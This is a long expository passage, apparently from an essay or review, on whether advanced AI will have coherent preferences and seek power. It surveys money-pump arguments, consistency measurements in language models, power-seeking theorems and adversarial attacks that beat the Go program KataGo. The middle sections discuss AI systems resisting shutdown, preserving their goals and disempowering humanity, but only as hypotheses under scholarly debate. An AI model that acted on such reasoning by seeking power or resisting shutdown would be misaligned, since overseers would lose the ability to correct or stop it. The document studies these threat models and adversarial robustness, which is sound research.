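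| Independence | If it prefers A to B, it still does when each is only the prize in a lottery, with the same odds and the same consolation prize |
| Continuity | If it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse than B |

An agent's preferences satisfy all four exactly when there is a function $u$ on outcomes such that, for all options $X$ and $Y$,

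$$X \succeq Y \iff \sum_o p_X(o)\,u(o) \;\geq\; \sum_o p_Y(o)\,u(o).$$

Here $X \succeq Y$ means that the agent likes $X$ at least as much as $Y$, and $p_X(o)$ is the probability that $X$ leads to outcome $o$. This representation theorem shows that the agents that satisfy the axioms are the same agents whose preferences can be described as maximizing expected utility, whether or not they calculate any utilities. The theorem isn't about trades or losses, so it gives no reason to think that an agent will lose anything by violating an axiom. To show that it will, we need a separate money-pump argument for each axiom, with its own assumptions about what the agent foresees and how it chooses.

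The philosopher Johan Gustafsson worked through these arguments in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). The philosopher Adam Bales points out that the best available argument for continuity falls short of a money pump. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a risk of some terrible outcome, whether the risk is 10%, 0.1% or any smaller amount. The agent isn't certain to lose by doing this, though it may look extravagant. Designers might even want an AI to treat some outcomes as infinitely bad.

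Independence is contested too. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) argues that an agent can drop it without becoming exploitable. In the coin toss, for example, the person pays the second penny only because he or she reconsiders after the coin has landed. Someone who chose a plan before the toss and stuck to it would pay once and get the preferred gamble.

### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley challenged the claim that a capable agent must have complete preferences. Writers on AI risk had often appealed to "coherence theorems", according to which any agent that can't be represented as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to choose dominated strategies. Thornley examined the theorems they cited and concluded that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result doesn't concern dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments concern bets that guarantee a loss,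 but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky takes to be the real argument, concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Completeness needs an argument, because an agent can pick one of two options without either preferring it or being indifferent between them. Suppose you have to choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and you prefer neither. If you were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it. For many people it wouldn't, and Thornley calls this a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

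There is a money pump for agents with preferential gaps. In this example, the agent starts with the egg and a dollar, which it prefers to the egg alone, and it has a preferential gap between the album and each of those options.

```
Holding the egg and a dollar
├── keep them                    → ends with egg and dollar
└── swap them for the album
    ├── keep the album           → ends with album
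    └── swap it for the egg      → ends with egg, no dollar
```

Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences, so it might make both and lose a dollar for nothing. It can avoid this by following a rule Thornley suggests, which is never to choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. An agent that follows the rule may swap the egg and dollar for the album, but will then refuse the egg alone, because it has already turned down the egg and dollar, which it likes more. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences either, since it doesn't prefer the egg to the album. The tea drinker, by contrast, can escape its pump only by turning down a drink it prefers.

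The rule does require some competence. The agent has to remember what it turned down, and sometimes it has to look ahead. Suppose the trader burns the album after the first swap and offers the egg or nothing. The rule forbids both, since both are worse than the egg and the dollar. An agent that saw this coming would have kept what it had. Thornley shows that if an agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can predict its own later choices, the rule never makes it act against a preference. An agent with a poor memory might still lose the odd dollar, but that would be a fault in its memory, and completing its preferences is only one way to fix it. (Thornley and others hope to use preferential gaps to build AIs that don't resist shutdown.)

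Several people replied that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. Yudkowsky's essay uses the term for a large family of results of the form "if you aren't defeating yourself in this way, we can view you as consistent in that way", and Arbital's *Coherence theorems* uses it about as loosely. In one commenter's small example, we list how much an agent would pay to move from any situation to any other. If no round trip ever costs it money, its preferences can't run in a circle. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem, but it rules out only cycles, and it assumes completeness by giving the agent a price for every move. By the end they mostly disagreed about words. The commenter thought coherence theorems alone can't establish AI risk, because one also has to argue that the AI will have goals.

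John Wentworth and David Lorell wanted a theorem with no trades in it at all. In *A simple toy coherence theorem* the world passes through a series of states, chance plays no part, and the agent cares only about the state at the final time $T$. The value of being in state $S$ at an earlier time is then the value of the best state it can reach next:

$$V(S,t) = \max_{S'} V(S',t+1).$$

Wentworth and Lorell prove that some patterns of behaviour are optimal for values over final states only if all final states are equally good. For example, suppose an agent can move between any two of three rooms but always stays where it is. If this behaviour is optimal, room 1 must be at least as good as room 2, because the agent doesn't leave room 1 for room 2. Room 2 must also be at least as good as room 1, because the agent doesn't go to room 1 when it starts in room 2. The same holds for the other pairs,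 so all three rooms must be equally good.

This theorem is useful here because it applies even if the agent is imperfect and nobody is exploiting it. Wentworth and Lorell note that if the agent is only approximately optimal, its inconsistent choices show that the rooms are nearly equal in value instead of exactly equal. But the proof fails when there is uncertainty about the current state, and most of the difficulty in real decisions comes from uncertainty.

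It also doesn't answer Thornley. An agent with a preferential gap between every pair of rooms might well stay wherever it starts. The theorem correctly implies that no interesting utility function describes this agent, but the agent never ends up in a room it likes less than another it could have reached. Wentworth and Lorell reply to such cases that coherence concerns only the preferences an agent reveals in its choices. That is a reasonable definition, but it allows an agent to be incoherent without losing anything it cares about.

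### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had raised a different objection, which Grace (2021) restates in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* before replying to it. The objection is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A creature that lies on the ground and twitches is a perfect maximiser if its utility is 1 for making exactly those twitches at exactly those moments and 0 for anything else. The tea drinker is a maximiser too if it wanted all along to hold each drink in turn, just as a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home hasn't fallen for a money pump.

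The claim that an AI will maximise expected utility predicts nothing until someone specifies what the utility depends on. Wentworth and Lorell answer that coherence is always about utility over some particular thing, which in their theorem is the final state. They had to stipulate this because, if the agent may also value what happens along the way, every policy is optimal for some set of values. Their theorem therefore applies to an AI that already cares mainly about distant outcomes, and a money pump can't show that an AI will care about them.

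Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, accepts Shah's logic but thinks it misses how coherence could matter. In her view, coherence only has to make some behaviours more likely than others, even if it rules none out. And although an observer can always invent preferences to fit what an agent does, the agent may have real ones that conflict. Grace imagines an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for \$5 a week, upgrades to \$7 for added morning classes, and then takes \$1 off for agreeing to come only in the evenings. It now pays \$1 a week more than it did at first, for classes that its owner can't attend. An observer could explain this by saying that the assistant loves talking to gym salespeople. But if it actually wants its owner to have money and a good membership, both the assistant and whoever built it have a reason to change how it chooses.

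Grace describes three ways AI systems could become more consistent. An agent may repair its own preferences, its makers may repair them, or consistent agents may outcompete inconsistent ones. The repaired agent will probably resemble the old one. If it used to trade a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones, it will probably settle on about twelve, and it's very unlikely to start caring intensely about one exact sequence of twitches. An inconsistent agent wastes effort, like two people who want to go to different places and keep swapping the driver's seat. The repaired agent will waste less, so it will push harder towards whatever it already wanted.

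This seems right, but Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. Humans have been under it for hundreds of thousands of years and still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds that some possible systems may face no such pressure, because they have no preferences that their choices could thwart.

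### How strong is the pressure?

Bales doubts that competitive pressure would be strong enough to make an advanced AI immune to money pumps. Companies face fierce competition, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even when every member's preferences are consistent. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y from best to worst, while Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Boards still vote this way, presumably because the cycles rarely do much harm or because voting has other benefits.

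To exploit an agent's inconsistent preferences, someone needs to know what they are, want to take advantage of them, and have the right goods to trade. Someone who meets these conditions can usually find an easier method. Fraud, trading on better information, and military threats all work on people with perfectly consistent preferences. Becoming consistent also takes effort that an AI could put into understanding financial markets instead, which might protect it from more losses. Bales also notes that consistency could be a problem when an AI designs its own successor. If the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a consistent successor must lack one of those preferences. The successor might then pay to swap C for A, which the original AI would consider a change for the worse.

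Bales concludes that AIs will probably move towards expected-utility maximisation without reaching it, and will come closest in situations that they meet often or that carry a serious risk of exploitation.

If an agent distinguishes outcomes by 30 yes-or-no features, there are about a billion possible outcomes and more than $10^{17}$ pairs of them, so no agent will compare every pair. But an agent that notices it is back where it started with less money, and refuses to repeat the trades, loses money only once. The tea drinker would lose three pence. A bounded agent can therefore protect itself from most pumps with a good memory and a little suspicion, without changing its preferences.

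An agent with inconsistent preferences can also waste resources every day without anyone exploiting it. An AI that pays \$3 for an hour of computing on one project, but turns down the same hour at \$2 for an equally valuable project, loses something each time. So we should expect an agent to become consistent first about resources it trades constantly, such as money, time and computing power. Its choices between rare and strange outcomes could stay inconsistent indefinitely.

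Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation, but adds that people might not be able to detect the remaining inconsistencies. If an AI goes in circles only in ways too subtle for humans to notice, they may as well treat it as coherent. This applies the earlier idea of efficiency relative to humans to preferences. Another AI that could detect the circles could still exploit them.

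### Measuring consistency in language models

Bales's exploiter had to know the agent's preferences. That is easy with language models, because anyone can ask a model the same questions thousands of times, and several groups have done so.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from a list of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, pooled the answers, and fitted a model in which every outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and some noise $\sigma_x$:

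$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ turns the scaled difference into a probability. This fitted the more capable models better. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, whereas an agent that chose by coin toss would produce cycles in 25%. The larger models' utilities for gambles were also closer to the average utility of the possible results. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

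These are impressive numbers for systems that nobody trained to have a utility function. But pooling the answers from both orderings of the options hides one kind of inconsistency. A model that always answers "A" would look indifferent between every pair of outcomes, even though it reverses its choice whenever the options are swapped.

Another result in the same study is evidence against consistency. Asked to choose between \$1,000 now and larger sums later, GPT-4o discounted the future hyperbolically, as humans tend to, and a hyperbolic curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones. An agent that discounts this way can reverse its choices as time passes. Suppose it divides the value of a payment $n$ months away by $1 + 0.2n$. It will prefer \$1,000 now to \$1,100 next month, but \$1,100 in thirteen months to \$1,000 in twelve. If it applies the same formula a year from now, it will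 want the \$1,000 instead. A trader can therefore charge it once to swap the earlier payment for the later one, and again a year later to swap back. Mazeika and colleagues didn't test for such reversals. But while the larger models they tested had fewer preference cycles, they also fitted more closely a discount curve that makes this other kind of money pump possible.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments described by their expected return and their risk. The models ranked the investments consistently or almost consistently, and rejected options that were worse in both respects. All were risk-averse, to different degrees. But moving an option on the menu could change how much a model valued it, as could adding a third investment that no sensible investor would choose. These effects rarely reversed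 a clear preference and mattered mostly when two options were close. A seller who writes the menu could use them to tip close decisions even if the model's preferences don't form a cycle.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) most directly challenges the idea of a single utility function. Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, to compare every pair from four lists of 50 items. The models judged which joke was funnier, which city was larger, which isotope had the longer half-life, and whom a runaway car should kill. The researchers varied the wording, the order and the labels, and asked each question repeatedly. They then tested a condition that any single ranking must satisfy if the noise is equally large for all items. For example, if a model picks X over Y 90% of the time, and Y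 over Z 80% of the time, it should pick X over Z at least 90% of the time.

All seven models broke this condition on all four tasks, even when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

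Chawla and colleagues think a model may contain several consistent rankings and use different ones for different answers, so that its average behaves like Bales's company board. A statistical model with up to five rankings predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, and did best on the half-lives and the car dilemmas. Some of the inconsistency looks more like confusion than rival values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one.

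This is weaker evidence against *Utility Engineering* than it may seem. Mazeika and colleagues let the noise differ between outcomes, and a single ranking with uneven noise can break the 90% condition without any cycle. A model that is sure how X and Y compare but unsure about Z might pick X over Y nearly always but X over Z only 75% of the time. Uneven noise can't explain cycles like the athlete's, but the condition also counts milder violations. The newer study's models were also small, with at most about 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models were the most consistent. One ranking was enough to describe the choices of Gemma 4 31B, one of the larger models in the newer study, on three of the four tasks. These results concern whether a model's preferences fit together, which is separate from error incoherence,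 or how much its mistakes vary between attempts.

Even a model with a consistent ranking may not act on it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If a piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of other models compared the pieces without knowing which outcome was at stake.

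Across 8,400 pairs, the piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Pieces written under a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of their comparisons, so the models weren't already doing their best. The stakes in the test may have been too similar, since even the low-ranked outcomes saved lives in three of the four groups. The models did write worse when winning would fund something harmful, and those pieces won only 40.5% of the time against pieces with no sponsor.

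## Power-seeking theorems for optimal and for error-prone agents

An agent with perfectly consistent preferences could want anything, so consistency alone doesn't make it dangerous. People who worry about AI usually also rely on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival. Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made it central to his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI that wants to fetch coffee and one that wants to compute digits of π both have a reason to stay on, because neither can do its task once someone switches it off. Money, computing power and greater intelligence would help with both tasks. Each AI also has a reason to protect its goal, because it would get less of what it wants now if someone changed that goal. Bostrom concluded that a superintelligence would probably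 pursue all of these things, and might remove people as threats or use them as raw material.

The argument goes from "this would be useful" to "the agent will pursue it", but the philosopher Dmitri Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that the second doesn't follow from the first. Gallow could use a billion dollars for many projects but isn't trying to become a billionaire, because the money wouldn't be worth the time. For an AI sent to buy milk, stopping to upgrade its own mind would just delay the errand. To predict what an agent will pursue, we have to compare the benefits and drawbacks of its options.

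### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) made that comparison mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent acts in a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential choice. The model has a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between them (sometimes randomly), and a reward for being in each state. A discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. An optimal policy always chooses the action with the highest expected total discounted reward. Turner and colleagues hold the states and actions fixed, vary the rewards, and ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

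Consider a world with a single fork. The left branch leads to one final state, A. The right branch leads to a junction where the agent can choose B, C or D. If A has the highest reward, the optimal agent goes left. Swapping A's reward with that of B, C or D makes it go right. If the four rewards are all different, there are 24 ways to assign them to the states, and the optimal agent goes left in 6 of them and right in 18.

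In the theorems, "most reward functions" means that, for any set of rewards, most ways of arranging them among the states favour the larger branch. This is a count of arrangements, and turning it into a probability requires knowing how likely each arrangement is. If the rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, all arrangements are equally likely. Each of the four final states then has a 1/4 chance of being the best, and three of them are on the right, so the optimal agent goes right with probability 3/4.

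The argument requires a symmetry between the branches: after swapping the labels of some states, the agent must be able to do in the larger branch everything it could do in the smaller one. Few real environments have this symmetry at every step. The condition is easier to meet if the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, because then only the places where it can settle matter. In Pac-Man, a player who avoids the nearest ghost can settle in thousands of places, while a player who runs into it can settle in only one. For most reward functions, therefore, the optimal long-run player stays alive. Turner and colleagues infer that similar agents would tend to resist being shut down.

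They define the power of a state $s$ as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over reward functions $R$:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\!\left[V^{*}_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Here $V^{*}_R$ is the highest total reward the agent can expect. The formula subtracts the reward for $s$ itself, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction turns the total into an average per step. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, an agent that has been shut down has power 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states has power 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

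### An agent that makes mistakes

All of this assumes an optimal agent, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. Suppose that the agent at the fork chooses optimally most of the time, but tosses a coin between the branches in a fraction $e$ of cases. It goes right with probability

$$0.75\,(1-e) + 0.5\,e = 0.75 - 0.25\,e.$$

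An agent that tosses the coin one time in five still goes right 70% of the time. The tendency weakens as $e$ grows, but disappears only when every choice is a coin toss.

Other kinds of mistake have different effects:

| How the agent errs | Chance that it goes right |
|---|---|
| It tosses a coin between the branches a fraction $e$ of the time | $0.75 - 0.25e$ |
| It aims for a random final state a fraction $e$ of the time | 0.75 |
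| It misjudges every reward by a random amount | 0.75 |
| It goes left out of habit a fraction $e$ of the time | $0.75(1-e)$ |
| It knows that it will choose blindly at the junction | 0.5 |

However badly an agent misjudges rewards, it turns right as often as a perfect agent if its errors follow the same distribution for all four states. This is because each state is still equally likely to look best. The agent ends up with lower rewards but is just as likely to keep its options open. A bias towards turning left can reverse this tendency. If the agent turns left out of habit in more than a third of its choices, it turns left more often than right overall.

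The last row describes an agent that expects to be unable to tell B, C and D apart on reaching them. To this agent, the right branch is worth only the average of the three rewards. If the reward distribution is symmetric, that average is higher than A's reward exactly half the time. Having more options is useful only to an agent that expects to choose among them better than chance.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, extends the results about power to nearly optimal policies. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the assumption of optimality with a property called retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing the settings that specify its goal can redirect it from one outcome to another. For example, a satnav is retargetable because it will plan a route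 to any address you type in.

Suppose each setting that makes a procedure favour the outcomes in set A can be rearranged into $n$ settings that make it favour set B instead, with no rearranged setting counted twice. Turner and Tadepalli prove that at least $n$ times as many settings then favour B as favour A. The proof uses the same kind of count as the fork example and doesn't require the agent to choose well.

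A small version of Pac-Man, in which the player can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple, illustrates this. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. A player who always picks the best outcome survives in four of the six. So does a player who always picks the worst, even though this player is wrong every time. A third player picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3. This player always survives in two of the six cases and has an even chance in the other four, so it is never more likely to die than to survive.

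However, retargetability requires some competence. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, far more outcomes lie outside the first room than inside it. But the learning algorithm DQN explored so poorly that it never found the way out, so no choice of rewards could have made it leave. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores far better, and Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be much more retargetable. They speculate that more capable systems are generally more retargetable, so AI systems would become more inclined to seek power as they improved.

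The agent also has to aim at outcomes and not just at its next move. Suppose a player at the start of the game will die unless it climbs down a ladder, which is one of five possible actions. If it values only the actions themselves, most reward functions will lead it to choose one of the other four and die.

### Where the goals come from

Designers try to specify good rewards for an AI rather than shuffling them at random. Turner and colleagues grant this, but think it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that we therefore can't infer much about a particular agent by counting the arrangements of rewards that favour power-seeking. For example, Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make Thorstad a robber, but it doesn't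 follow that Thorstad could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of arrangements that favour crime, without making Thorstad more likely to commit one.

Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions would send the agent there. Engineers could then make an AI safe just by telling it about Dreamland. The obvious reply, that an agent would hardly care which sheep it was counting, gives up the counting argument because it admits that the number of states doesn't settle what the agent will do.

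In the fork, if we divide A into ten outcomes with independent rewards, the optimal agent goes right only 3 times in 13, or about 23% of the time. Coin-toss errors alone could never push the share of right turns below 50%. The prediction is therefore more sensitive to how the modeller divides up the outcomes, and to whether the agent cares about the divisions, than to random mistakes.

### How much power, and at what price

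Most agents may want some power, but few may want enough to be dangerous. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month but wouldn't rob a bank, and very few people try to rule the world. To argue for catastrophe, one has to show that AIs would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. In the theorems, an agent has power if it is well placed to achieve its goals, and that could equally be true of an agent that wants to save the whales. Thorstad adds that language models can already recognise monstrous plans, although the nanny could have done so too. He cites GPT-4o's refusal to consider giving everyone tumours to cure cancer faster.

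In a more technical criticism, Gallow grants that an AI is ideally rational and that its desires are a random sample from all possible desires. In a one-off choice between any two acts, the AI is then equally likely to prefer either. With more options or a series of choices, Gallow identifies biases towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping the AI's current desires, and towards having more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, acquiring resources or self-improvement.

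The third bias is toward options that lead to more choices, but Gallow denies that it amounts to self-preservation. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Because playing leads to more choices, an agent with random desires is more likely to play. Gallow's agents may also care about how they reach an outcome, not just the outcome itself. An AI that loves calculating π might not want to stop calculating in order to conquer anyone.

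In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the second bias. They argue that a rational agent doesn't need to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal isn't failing to take the means to a goal it still has. This may show that dropping a goal isn't irrational, but an agent that judges the change beforehand, by its current goal, could still have a reason to prevent it.

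Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) replies to Gallow and to Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Tarsney counts one position as more powerful than another if the agent could bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that it could from the other, plus some that it couldn't. An expected-utility maximiser with random goals is then more likely to choose the more powerful position. If that position extends the agent's options in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will give something up or take some risk to reach it. Survival usually counts as more powerful than death, because a living agent can generally get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing.

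But many positions can't be ranked this way. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the others equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that would be happy with all but one outcome prefers the first position, where it is certain to succeed, to the second, where its chance is 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3. We can't predict which position an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals.

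Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would serve almost any goal. The agent's control wouldn't have to be perfect, since near-absolute power is nearly as attractive as absolute power. In a world of strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and uses up resources, convergence may predict little. *The Veto Variable* avoids assuming any distribution over goals, but concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size isn't enough to make a prediction.

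The argument for power-seeking applies even to an agent that makes mistakes, if the agent aims at outcomes beyond its next move, can reach enough of them, and expects to make some use of the options it keeps open. Assuming a flawless agent wouldn't answer the argument's critics either, since Gallow grants perfect rationality and still finds only weak biases. Evidence about which goals training produces, and what an AI would give up for power, would do more to settle the dispute. Whether an error-prone AI that sought power would succeed is a separate question.

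## KataGo: a superhuman Go program with an exploitable weakness

Nobody can test how often a superintelligence would blunder, but researchers have looked for mistakes in programs that already far exceed people at one task, especially programs that play Go. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. The empty points beside a group are its "liberties", and the opponent captures the whole group by filling the last of them.

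Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, so no machine can check them all. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a top professional in 2016, and three years later David Wu published KataGo, which became the strongest Go program open to the public. Its neural network proposes moves for a given position and estimates the chance of winning. A tree search then explores where the most promising moves lead, using the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. Each step of the search is called a "visit", and more visits generally mean stronger play. KataGo trains by playing against itself, and the network learns to propose the moves that the search selected and to predict who will win.

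*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates that KataGo's network plays like a weak professional without search. Above 128 visits per move, KataGo is better than any human.

### An opponent trained against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It began with a random network and played against frozen copies of KataGo, which did not learn from the games. In self-play, a program predicts its opponent's replies by assuming that the opponent plays as it does. The adversary instead predicted KataGo's replies using KataGo's own network, which it could run on any position without access to the numbers inside it. Since a random player would lose every game to the full program, training began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger one each time the adversary was winning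 often enough.

The first weakness the adversary found involved passing. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The adversary secured one corner and scattered some doomed stones across the rest of the board, which KataGo controlled. Human players usually agree to remove such stones before they count the score. Under the rules used in KataGo's training, the stones stay, and KataGo gets no points for the empty space around them. KataGo could have captured them but passed instead. The adversary then passed too and won. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo lost 247, and after its last stone it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%.

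This adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. But KataGo without search isn't superhuman, and the trick stopped working when KataGo searched with 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues also defeated the adversary with a simple patch that barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. However, the patch also stopped KataGo from passing in standoffs where passing is the right move because whoever moves first loses stones, and another adversary learned to steer the patched program into them.

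Training a new adversary against the patched program exposed a more serious weakness, which works roughly like this:

1. The adversary places a small group that looks dead.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join into a ring.
3. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from outside.
4. It captures the ring, which is large enough to decide the game.

KataGo can easily save its stones until late in this process, often by capturing the small group inside the ring. Wang and colleagues think someone who had played for only a few months might see how to do this. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

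| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | no search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last row covers only 50 games, so the true rate could be from about 58% to 84%. Even 58% would be remarkable, because ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

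Extra search helped to some extent. Wang and colleagues revisited KataGo's last chance to win in each of ten games it had lost to an earlier version of the adversary. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight. But as the adversary trained against deeper search, its traps took more moves to close, which made them harder to foresee. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

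### Strength is not a single scale

The adversary is terrible at Go, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. A novice on the research team beat the adversary, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

No rating can describe this. On the Elo scale, which chess and Go players use, a player rated $d$ points above an opponent should win with probability

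$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, which would put it about 620 Elo points above KataGo, but its results against people would put it thousands of points below. Ratings make sense only if a player who beats strong opponents can generally beat weaker ones too, and this isn't true of a player that specialises in one opponent's mistakes.

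A rating measures average performance, while an attacker cares about the worst case. If $W(o)$ is KataGo's chance of beating opponent $o$, then

$$\text{average} = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim D}[W(o)], \qquad \text{worst case} = \min_{o \in O} W(o),$$

where $D$ is the usual mix of opponents and $O$ is everyone who might turn up. Suppose rings decide one ordinary game in 10,000, and KataGo loses all of those games. Its average win rate falls by at most a hundredth of a percentage point, which no tournament would reveal and which self-play has little reason to correct. An opponent who can produce a ring at will wins nearly every time. Even a bounded-optimal program could have a flaw like this.

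People can also exploit the flaw without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the team, learned the attack by studying records of the adversary's games. Pelrine then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available on the server at the time, a version of KataGo that someone else had set up. Pelrine also beat the bot after giving it nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. The attack also worked against Leela Zero, a separate Go program, at 100,000 visits per move, and other players have used it against several other Go programs.

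The adversary itself did much worse against programs it hadn't trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Pelrine had understood the general idea and could adapt it to each opponent. This matters for security because an attacker could study a program that anyone can download, then use what they learned against one they can't inspect.

### Three attempts at a repair

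A novice can be taught to avoid this weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against it, judging each by training new attackers against the defended program.

In December 2022 Wu introduced the first defence by starting a small share of KataGo's training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with rings in them. After about a year of this training, the original adversary no longer won any games. But when Tseng and colleagues retrained it against the defended program, it won as much as 92% of the time with a slight variation on its original attack. The retrained attack used only 8% as much computing power as the defence.

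They also found an attack without rings. It induces KataGo to give away two stones in a position where it needs to recapture but the rule against repeating a board position forbids doing so. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but did less well against deeper search. After Wu added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training, those attacks almost stopped working. Another round of retraining the attacker then produced a version that builds bigger rings, and it beat the May 2024 network.

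The second defence automated this arms race. In each of nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final program was still far better than any human, and it beat every attacker it had faced in training, usually in more than 95% of games with a moderate amount of search. But it lost 42% of games at 65,536 visits to an attacker that had trained against it after the last round. A separate attacker, which had not trained against any of the intermediate versions, won 81% of games at 512 visits after training with less than 5% as much compute as the program.

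For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, while a transformer can relate distant parts directly. The transformer played at about the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals, but it was no less vulnerable to attack.

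| Defence | Attacker | Visits per move | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known positions, May 2024 network | Retrained, with bigger rings | 4,096 | 75% |
| Known positions, May 2024 network | Retrained, with bigger rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Continued from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |
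| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Retrained on the transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

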